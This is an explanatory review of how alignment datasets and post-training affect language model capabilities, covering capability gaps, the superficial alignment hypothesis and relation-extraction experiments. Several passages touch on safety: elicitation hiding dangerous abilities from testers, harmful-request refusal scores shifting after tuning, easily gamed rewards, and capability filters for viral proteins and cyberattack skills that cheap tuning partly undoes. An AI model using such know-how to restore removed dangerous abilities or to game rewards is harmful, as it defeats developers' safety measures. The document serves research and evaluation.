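# Missing tasks in alignment datasets, and how tuning on narrow tasks affects the general capability of language models

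## How language models are tuned to follow instructions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities in two phases. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on trillions of words of general text. In post-training, they tune the same network on a much smaller body of material, called an alignment dataset, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. This dataset may contain example answers, judgements of which of two answers is better, or tasks with an automatic reward. No alignment dataset can cover every task that people will bring to a model, and some cover little besides one task. Researchers therefore study how well a tuned model does at tasks its alignment data left out, and how tuning on a single task affects its other abilities.

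### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

An invented request illustrates how the training signal changes from one step to the next. A lawyer pastes in a short supply contract and writes, "List every date in this contract, with the event it governs." The contract has three dates. The parties signed on 3 March 2025, delivery is due by 1 June 2025, and the agreement expires on 28 February 2027.

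In pretraining, the network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the contract were in the pretraining text, training would make "2027" more probable after "expires on 28 February". Pretraining does not reward the network for answering a user. Given the lawyer's message, a model that has only been pretrained may well add another clause to the contract, or a second question, because text of that kind often follows such passages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page differs from doing what a user asks.

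A model that does badly on a task may still have the ability to do it. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that OpenAI's GPT-3 did much better at reading comprehension when the prompt included a few solved examples than when it contained only the question. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light tuning.

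Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. The developer supplies the lawyer's prompt together with a good answer, say a three-line list of dates and events. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The model receives the prompt as input, but the loss usually covers only the response, counting every token of one reference answer. Training therefore gives no credit for an equally correct answer in a different layout.

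Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. SFT for the family's reasoning model used 45.4 billion tokens, less than one per cent of that number, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a related model. SFT for the related model's ordinary chat version used 3.4 billion.

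Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers. Suppose the model writes two answers to the lawyer, and answer A has all three dates while answer B omits the expiry date. A person, or another model acting as judge, marks A as better. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose method later systems followed, Ouyang and colleagues first trained a separate reward model to predict such choices, then tuned the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final tuning against the reward model. The comparisons were noisy, since labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Even so, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

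Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey, gives the objective that these methods share. The model should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward, p the model under training and p₀ a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. It works on the pair itself and lowers

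loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when A gains probability relative to B, each measured against its probability under the reference model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can also work without human judgement when a program can check the result. The model writes, say, eight answers to the lawyer, and the program compares each list with the correct one and gives 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method that Song also describes, then compares each reward with the group's average. If three answers are right, the average is 0.375, so training makes the right answers, at 0.625 above average, more probable and the wrong ones, at 0.375 below, less probable. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. For this reason,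 Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a post-training recipe from Amazon, dropped prompts that the model already solved and, in most stages, prompts that it never solved.

Recent recipes chain many such steps. Rufus-Air has eight: SFT, then RL for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and finally RL on preferences. Chang and colleagues put the most easily gamed rewards last, so that the model is optimized for them for less time.

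### What alignment datasets contain

The first large instruction collections recast existing academic tasks as instructions. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues took 62 public datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. The templates turned film reviews labelled positive or negative into requests to judge a review. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, so that the model had to write a review instead. NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* lists several similar collections, including Natural Instructions, with 193,000 examples from 61 tasks, and P3, with prompts for 177.

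These collections covered many tasks but resembled actual use rather poorly. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, 45.6% were for text generation and 11.2% for brainstorming. Classification, which is common in the academic sets, made up 3.5%, and extraction, which includes the lawyer's request, made up 1.9%. The team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on a similar collection called T0, and had labelers compare the results with a baseline tuned on human-written demonstrations. The labelers preferred the FLAN version to the baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT.

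By 2023, chat data had become common, some written by people and some generated by models. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 examples, including some that involved extracting information from Wikipedia. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples for less than $500. Another dataset consisted of 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

The mixtures of 2025 and 2026 are larger and lean much more towards code, mathematics and tool use. The SFT set for Olmo 3's chat model has 2.15 million prompts. FLAN survives in it as about 4%. Tool use makes up about 11%, mathematics 13%, code 15%, and logic puzzles and other reasoning problems with checkable answers 22%. Chang and colleagues published a newer breakdown, of the nine million examples in Rufus-Air's SFT stage, and counted it in two ways:

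| Category | Share of examples | Share of trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General agent (conversations with tool calls) | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Coding agent (multi-step software work) | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The two columns differ because worked solutions in mathematics and software are long. Tool conversations are the largest category by examples but only the fourth largest by tokens, so any claim about how well a dataset covers a task needs to specify which unit is used. All the data came from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation, and other models had written the answers in several of them.

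Six categories are also too coarse to show whether a dataset includes a given task. Contract extraction, for example, could be part of general chat or missing entirely. Some developers use much narrower categories. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, describes a taxonomy of 1,511 categories, which its developers use to set quotas and to request synthetic examples where they find gaps. Code makes up 30.58% of the tokens in their mix, and instruction following makes up 1.29%.

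### Two questions about the data

A tuned model may do badly at specialised tasks that its alignment data left out, and a dataset can lack a task's format even when it covers the subject. *AutoIndexer* (2026), a report on a language model that can write text out of order, describes such a case. Its developers found no mathematics in the eight well-known instruction sources they started with, so they added some. After tuning, scores still fell on certain tests, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Those tests put several solved problems into the prompt before the real one, whereas every training example had been a single bare instruction. The developers attributed the drop to the missing format and devoted about 17% of the training mix to fixing this.

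Tuning a model almost entirely on one task or domain may weaken its other abilities. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers tuned separate copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. SFT and then RL for mathematics raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 7.0 to 36.8, but the same copy's score on a test of tool use fell from 25.3 to 19.8. The lower score is probably close to the test's floor, since a failed merger of several copies, which scored 0.0 on MATH, still scored 19.7 on tool use. The mathematics copy had apparently lost most of the original model's limited ability to use tools.

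The same experiment shows why these are different questions. The copy tuned for tool use scored 46.4, 21 points more than the original model, so the original model had a capability gap before any tuning on mathematics. The copy tuned for mathematics then scored 5.5 points below the original model, which is a loss. A model can have a gap in a skill it never had, because a gap is measured against an outside reference such as a specialist, whereas a loss is measured against the parent model and can occur only if the parent had some of the skill.

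A model can lose gains from an earlier stage of training because, as Chang and colleagues point out, every later stage changes the same parameters. Their ordering of stages therefore does not protect earlier gains. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Rufus-Air's score rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the stage that trained it on such work and was back at 65.6 at the end of the pipeline, though changes this small could be noise.

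Tuning a model to fill a gap in its alignment data may weaken its other abilities. Suppose the lawyer's chat model keeps missing dates because its alignment data had almost no extraction examples. The firm tunes it on 20,000 contracts, each paired with a list of dates, and it stops missing them. Then a colleague asks for a summary of a lease in French and gets a list of dates. Ettinger and colleagues found a milder loss when they added mathematics examples to a small general mix. The score on MATH rose from 6.6 to 14.2, while the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas", fell from 61.7 to 54.0. Developers try to avoid such trade-offs by adjusting the proportions of the mix. For example, *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes how too large a share of long reasoning examples weakened instruction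 following, and how the team rebalanced the mix in response.

### Why this matters for safety

People judge alignment training partly by its alignment tax, which is how much worse a model gets at other tasks when it is trained to be helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, because it gives them a reason to leave very capable systems unaligned.

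The other reason is that developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing the tuned version, and regulators rely on similar tests for evidence of risk. A low score on a hazardous task may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the alignment data never showed it the task's format, in which case a better prompt or a little tuning could bring the ability out. A tester who mistakes the second case for the first will underestimate the danger.

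Tuning a model further after it has been tested can change how safe it is, in ways that its earlier scores don't predict. In the experiment with separate copies, the original model scored 52.8 on HarmBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. One copy tuned for mathematics fell to 32.2, while another, tuned for mathematics on a different mix of data, rose to 66.6.

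## What a capability gap is and how its cause can be tested

A capability gap is a shortfall on a task against a stated reference, which can be a specialist model, the model's parent, or the same model with a different prompt. The lawyer's chat model may match its parent and still do much worse than it would under a better prompt. The reference matters because a low score can have different causes, and each needs a different remedy. A model that never learned to do the task needs more training. If the model did learn, but ordinary prompts don't bring the ability out, a better prompt may be enough. If tuning suppressed the ability, the tuning has to change.

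### Three causes of a low score

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested a model on facts it had almost certainly never learned. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining text of Meta's Llama-3-8B ends, and asked the model about each one, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The pretrained model answered 8% of the questions correctly. When knowledge is missing, rewording the question should not help much, and the score should rise substantially only when someone supplies the facts, in the prompt or through further training. Some answers can be guessed, though, so the score need not start at zero. After tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about the events, the model got 32% right, probably by making better guesses.

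A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to elicit. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave three pretrained models the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K with no examples or explanation, and the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. The researchers then searched for the shortest computer program that would make each model do well. Such a program could contain a prompt, some training examples or a few extra weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. The count excludes standard software libraries, and the model itself helps to compress the text, so the uncompressed material is longer. Still, so little information seems unlikely to teach arithmetic to a model that had no ability in it. An ability the model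 already has should appear after a short prompt or a handful of examples, and should extend to problems that the examples do not cover.

Tuning can suppress something the parent model did well. If it has, the parent should beat the tuned model, and gentler tuning should do less harm. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compares two ways of tuning Meta's LLaMA-2 models on instruction datasets. Full tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, so the result stays closer to the parent. The fully tuned models answered less accurately than the LoRA versions, and their errors often contained words from tuning examples about similar subjects. Further tests are needed to tell whether the tuning erased the parent's knowledge or only left it unused.

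A low score can have several of these causes at once. In relation extraction, which means finding related people, places and organisations in a text and identifying how they are related, a model might handle common relations well but lack knowledge of a rare relation's specialist meaning, and also fail to use the required answer format.

### What the tests can show

Five tests help to separate the causes, which lead to different predictions:

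| Test | Never learned | Learned but not elicited | Suppressed by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to the parent model | Fails with every prompt | Fails with plain prompts, does well with better ones | Does better than the tuned model |
| Recast the task in another format | Little change | Often a clear gain | A gain if the damage affects only some formats |
| Add a few solved examples to the prompt | A gain only if the examples contain the missing knowledge | A large gain | A gain if the ability is still within reach |
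| Tune briefly on the task | A gain limited to what the new data can teach | A fast gain, including on material absent from the new data | A fast return towards the parent's level |
| Retrain without the data in question | Removing the source of an ability removes the ability | Removing data in the task's format lowers the score, and a good prompt restores it | Removing the harmful tuning data raises the score |

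The most direct test for suppression is to compare the tuned model with its parent. If the parent does well and the tuned model does badly, the tuning caused the loss, as with the model that became worse at using tools when researchers tuned it for mathematics. If both do badly, suppression is unlikely, but the test doesn't show whether the parent lacked the ability or the prompt failed to elicit it.

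The comparison may also understate the parent's ability, because the parent continues questions instead of answering them. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by feeding the parent the tuned model's answer, one token at a time, and checking how highly the parent ranked each next token. With LoRA, the parent would generally have chosen the same token as the tuned model, and most of the differences came in the first 5% of each sentence. Full tuning changed token choices throughout. This is good evidence that LoRA mainly alters how sentences begin, but weaker evidence of what the parent could do alone, because the parent has the tuned model's answer so far to build on.

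Changing a task's format can reveal knowledge that a model did not show in the original format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts through a model's pretraining in six formats. Once the model could retrieve a fact in one format, the researchers checked whether it could also retrieve it in a second format by the expected point in training. It could in 72.3% of cases when the second format was multiple choice, but in only 31.9% when it was sentence completion. A model that cannot finish "The capital of Australia is" may therefore still pick Canberra from a list. If a model succeeds in a new format that does not make guessing easy, it has at least some of the knowledge. Failure in every format tested is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because an untested format might work.

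Examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so any gain must come from what the model already had or from what the examples contain. For English-to-French translation, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only 3,992 bits to raise the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That is about 500 bytes, too little to hold much French, so the gain looks like elicitation of an ability the model already had. But if the prompt for a news question included a report of the event, a correct answer would show only that the model can read. Failure can also mislead, because a model tuned only on single instructions without examples may do worse when solved examples come first, as the AutoIndexer paper found.

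### Training on the test task

Brief tuning is most informative when researchers give the same tuning to every model they compare. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Newer models did better on both, and they suspected this was partly because developers had begun putting test-like material, such as instruction data and question-and-answer templates, into pretraining. They call this practice "training on the test task". The test questions themselves stay out of the training data, so it is not cheating.

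To compare models that had used equal computing power, the researchers fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where C is the computing used in pretraining, c is the point (on the same logarithmic scale) below which models only guess, and r is the score that guessing earns. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, α is the gain from more computing, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models at the same level of computing. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

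Then they tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K, and tested them again. The lead of the newer models shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the tuning, and many that had scored no better than chance improved by ten points or more. The ranking of model families also changed. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had looked much better than the Pythia models, which had scored at chance, but after tuning both families followed the same trend.

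The researchers also created the lead on purpose. They tuned one set of the older models on the task data and left an identical set untuned, which produced a gap of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Tuning both sets afterwards closed the gap.

Recasting the tests gave the clearest evidence about knowledge. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, usually count as a model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the models instead saw the options listed and chose a letter, the newer ones led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Conversely, scoring MMLU by the most probable continuation cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but seem to have known little more than older ones for the same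 amount of computing.

The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. The tuning set had about 200 million tokens of worked solutions, and the models went through it three times. That is little training compared with pretraining, but enough to learn new methods from. The gap on GSM8K disappears, which shows that older and newer models do equally well after the same tuning, but not that the older ones could already solve the problems before it.

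A model's size also affects whether a gap looks like inability. Before tuning, models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² pretraining operations, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to beat it at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million parameters. Testing the small models only before tuning would have suggested that they were too small for the task.

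### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If so much of a model's score depends on preparation for the format, alignment data may teach little else. This idea goes back to *LIMA* (2023), whose researchers tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In a human study, people judged the new model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, according to an expert summary in *OpenScholar* (2024). The new model also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as much data. The superficial alignment hypothesis explains such results with an argument in four steps:

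1. A model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining.
2. Alignment mainly teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", in other words a style.
3. A model can pick up a style from few examples.
4. A small, well-chosen alignment dataset is therefore enough.

The LIMA experiment tests the conclusion only for chat. It supports the claim about pretraining indirectly. A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model much about the world, so the knowledge in its good answers must have come from pretraining.

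Ghosh and colleagues tested that claim more directly, counting both facts and skills as knowledge, and their results mostly support it. With LoRA, increasing the instruction data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly change the quality of answers, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. LoRA tuning on 1,000 general examples did better than full tuning on 326,000 and, on medical questions, better than full tuning on 52,000 medical examples. Full tuning changed what the models wrote, but the new content tended to make the answers worse. They concluded that instruction tuning, at least with the open datasets of the time, adds no useful knowledge or skills.

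This finding comes from single exchanges in open-ended chat. The team warned against applying it to tuning in general, because data meant to build a particular capability may be quite different from instruction data.

Raghavendra and colleagues used data of that kind and reached a different conclusion. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA-tuned copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K-tuned copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two copies' answers to those problems, preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's 84.4% of the time. This casts doubt on much of the evidence for the hypothesis, because both LIMA and Ghosh's team relied on judgements of answer quality, and a judge can favour a pleasant explanation even when its final answer is wrong.

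Raghavendra's team also found that accuracy rose with more data according to a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. In mathematics, the models had mostly learned the required layout after about 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Models can also learn new facts during tuning. When the team taught models about the news events from after the cutoff, those already tuned for multi-step reasoning learned and used the facts better than those that had only been pretrained.

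These results are clearly evidence against the idea that a small dataset is enough for every task, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about pretraining. The mathematics copy improved greatly from only 1,000 problems, which would be surprising if it had been learning arithmetic from scratch. As the researchers acknowledge, the reasoning errors that disappeared with more data could have done so because the model gained new skill or because it used old skill more reliably.

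*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its final layer alone, the layer that turns internal activity into token probabilities. Such changes made a pretrained model about as safe and as free of toxic language as a fully aligned one. The fully aligned model still scored higher on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. By this measure, alignment adds more than superficial knowledge for tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning.

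Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to look for elicited abilities only in the final layer, and that training this layer alone is an inefficient way to bring them out. They propose a more general measure. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, let

C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ.

The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a pretrained model makes this length very small. No one can compute the true minimum, so every program the researchers find gives only an upper bound. This version of the hypothesis doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be. Critics had taken the original to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. In this version, the amount of information needed can rise with the target score.

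The team applied the measure to models at different stages of training. Pretraining was clearly necessary. No program they tried could bring a randomly initialised seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 above 1.1% on GSM8K, whereas the pretrained model reached 67.6%. Post-training here mostly made an ability easy to reach. The pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score, while the post-trained version gained almost nothing from programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. Post-training also raised the best score the team could achieve. With SmolLM3, a smaller open model, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data of both models included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

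The hypothesis is therefore best supported as a claim about where most of the ability comes from. It is an unreliable guide to how much alignment data a specialised task needs, and a developer who applied it to mathematics would stop collecting data too early.

### When material is missing from pretraining

The hypothesis draws its line between pretraining and tuning, but developers now put instruction data on both sides of it. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, describe an open pretraining dataset of 211 billion tokens that combines web text, curated sources such as scientific papers, and a large share of instruction, reasoning and mathematics data. To find out which parts mattered, they trained three models from the beginning at a scale of 100 billion tokens, one on the full mix and two with a component missing. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and all scores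 run from 0 to 1:

| Pretraining data | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Without web text | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Without instruction and mathematics data | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Without the instruction and mathematics data, the model could hardly solve any arithmetic problems, while removing web text lowered its score by only six points. Because the researchers changed the data and kept the training method the same, the experiment shows that the instruction and mathematics data caused the high score. It can't show which part of that data was responsible, because the models trained without it lost GSM8K's own training problems, general mathematics and ordinary instructions all at once. IFEval scores did not fall, but all three are so low that there was little instruction following to lose.

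The low score also has two possible explanations. The model may never have learned arithmetic, or it may have learned some from other sources without learning to answer in the expected way. The older models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also scored near zero on GSM8K, and many improved sharply after tuning. A similar test of the model that scored 0.03 would show how much of its gap brief tuning could close.

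Developers sometimes leave material out of training data deliberately, to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from words. The researchers found that filtering viral proteins out of the pretraining data lowered performance on those proteins but largely preserved it on others. The effect was larger in larger models. Tuning on viral proteins then restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing even for the largest models.

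A fast gain from tuning does not prove that the model already had the ability. The filtered models had not trained on the missing proteins, yet they caught up cheaply, presumably because what they had learned from other proteins made the new ones easy to learn. The evidence is better when the tuning data contains only the format of the task and the model then succeeds on content the data did not include. For safety, whether the ability was already there matters less than the cost of tuning, because a filter offers little lasting protection if anyone with the model's weights and the right data can undo it for $80.

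Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model released in October 2026, is an example of omission at a later stage. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of this open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

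Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training, a stage that continues general training on selected data, and from the RL tasks, but kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited what K3 had learned in its original pretraining. This differs from the protein study, where the filtered data was missing from the start.

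The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points more than K3, and the released version scored 47.7 points more. The removed security data therefore added 9.5 points, and about five-sixths of the improvement remained without it. Some of that remainder may have come from practice in general coding, which, like finding and exploiting flaws, requires a close understanding of how programs behave. K3 may also have picked up security knowledge in pretraining that the longer RL then made easier to use, or the filter may have missed some relevant material. Testing K3 with better prompts would help to separate these explanations, because any security knowledge it already had should raise its score without new training.

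## Evidence that tasks missing from alignment datasets are done worse

Moonshot left security data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training on purpose, but many omissions are probably accidental. People who assemble an alignment dataset use the tasks they know about and have data for, so a specialised task may hardly appear. Some researchers look for the effect of such omissions by recasting a rare task in a common format and checking whether the score rises. Others change the training data and tune the model again. Changing the data gives much stronger evidence, but the most explicit argument that missing tasks are done worse relies on recasting.

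### Relation extraction

Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) made that argument in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*. In their version of relation extraction, the model receives a sentence, two entities from it and a fixed list of possible relations. It must choose the relation that the sentence expresses, or "none of the above" if the sentence expresses none of them.

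Their first premise is that instruction-tuned models were poor at this task for their size. They tested models on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, three of which are versions of the same collection, TACRED. They scored the models by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P, the precision, is the share of the relations named by the model that were right, and R, the recall, is the share of the relations in the data that the model found. "None of the above" does not count as a relation. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 47.6, and Google's FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion, averaged 46.5. The best earlier method averaged 50.1 with a model of only 900 million parameters, which had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. None of these models had received examples of the test task.

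The second premise is that the models were trained on very little relation extraction. Zhang and colleagues found no such tasks in FLAN, T0 or MetaICL, another academic collection. Relation extraction made up less than 0.5% of both an enlarged version of Natural Instructions, with 1,731 tasks, and the 1,836 tasks used to train FLAN-T5, which means nine tasks at most in the latter. Question answering was far more common, making up over 12% of the enlarged Natural Instructions, between 21% and 29% of FLAN, T0 and MetaICL, and 15% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted for InstructGPT.

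If lack of training on a task is the problem, the same question should become easier in a format that the models were trained on. One test sentence includes the words "Amanda Knox of Seattle is being cross-examined by prosecutors". In the plain format, the prompt names the two entities, Amanda Knox and Seattle, and the model has to reply with one of the dataset's own labels, such as "per:city_of_birth", "per:cities_of_residence" or "no_relation". In the paper's illustration, the model chooses the city of birth, which the sentence does not support.

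The multiple-choice format turns each label into a statement about the two entities. Option A is "Amanda Knox was born in the city Seattle". Option B is that she died there, option C is that she lives there, and option D is that she has no known relation to the city. The model now has to reply with a letter, and it correctly chooses C.

Recasting the task in this way raised the average score of six of the seven models below:

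| Model | Plain labels (F1) | Multiple choice (F1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 22.3 | 14.9 | −7.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | 39.8 | 43.9 | +4.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 43.2 | 45.9 | +2.7 |
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 40.1 | 46.0 | +5.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.6 | 55.8 | +8.2 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | 46.6 | 54.3 | +7.7 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 46.5 | 55.1 | +8.6 |

Three of the models now beat the earlier best of 50.1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had the ability, but instruction tuning had failed to bring it out because the data contained so few examples of the task.

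### Other explanations for the gain

Some individual scores fell, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT lost 0.7 points on TACRED, and FLAN-T5 XL lost 2.2 on one of the revised versions of TACRED. The three smallest FLAN-T5 models, with 80 to 780 million parameters, all did worse on the fourth dataset, SemEval, where every question had 19 options. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the small models could not handle such long prompts.

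The models also improved in different ways. On TACRED, text-davinci-003 improved in both precision (36.9 to 47.7) and recall (68.8 to 78.6), so it was clearly doing the task better. FLAN-T5 XXL's recall rose from 47.9 to 82.9, but its precision fell from 52.1 to 40.6. It named relations much more often, and a larger share of those it named were wrong. Its F1 still rose, but someone building a reliable database of relations might prefer the plain format.

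Recasting changes the wording of the labels as well as the type of task. "Amanda Knox lives in the city Seattle" is easier to interpret than "per:cities_of_residence", regardless of which tasks a model was trained on. To test whether clearer wording explained the gain, the researchers kept the plain format and added an explanation in ordinary words beside each label. On TACRED, text-davinci-003 gained 1.7 points from the explanations, compared with 11.3 from the full recasting. code-davinci-002 gained 0.5 from the explanations, and text-davinci-002 lost 3.9. The researchers concluded that the gain from recasting came mainly from the question-answering format.

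Another of their experiments makes that conclusion less secure. They kept the multiple-choice format and tried four ways of wording the options, again with text-davinci-003 on TACRED. Two sets of carefully written statements scored 56.6 and 59.4. Two clumsier sets that stayed close to the label names, for example "The relation between X and Y is top members or employees", scored 48.7 and 50.1, barely above the 48.1 of the plain format. Clear wording and multiple choice each added little alone. Most of the gain appeared only when the researchers combined them, which would not be expected if it came simply from practice with question answering.

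A different recasting, as textual inference, lowered text-davinci-003's average score from 47.6 in the plain format to 35.0. The researchers showed the model one statement at a time and asked whether the sentence implied it, contradicted it or did neither. If no statement reached a probability of 0.5, they counted the answer as "none of the above". This control shows that rewriting a task as statements is not enough to improve the score. But it is a poor test of the role of practice, because the format has other disadvantages. The model never compares the options with one another, and the researchers had no good way to choose the threshold. They also reported the control only for text-davinci-003, although FLAN-T5 would have been a better subject because its training data included this kind of textual inference.

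The result for code-davinci-002 is harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI's documentation describes code-davinci-002 as "a base model" and text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model built on it. A Microsoft moderator repeated this description in reply to Machida (2023), *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* If the base model had no instruction tuning, its gain of 4.1 points cannot have come from question-answering tasks in instruction data, and must have come from pretraining, where quizzes and exam papers are fairly common, or from the clearer options. text-davinci-002, which had been tuned on instructions, gained only 2.7 points, although the argument implies that it should have gained more than the base model.

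This evidence depends on what OpenAI meant by "base". *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an essay on the history of these models, also calls code-davinci-002 the base of text-davinci-002. But it says OpenAI had "very likely" already tuned code-davinci-002 on instructions, because that model could follow instructions and handle unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's own description seems more reliable, although a base model's pretraining can also include instruction data, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected of newer models.

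FLAN-T5 fits the argument better. Its training tasks are public, relation extraction was rare among them, and all five sizes gained from multiple choice, by between 4.2 and 8.6 points on average. But the researchers did not report the same test on T5, the model FLAN-T5 was made from. If T5 gained as much before instruction tuning, the instruction data could not explain FLAN-T5's gains.

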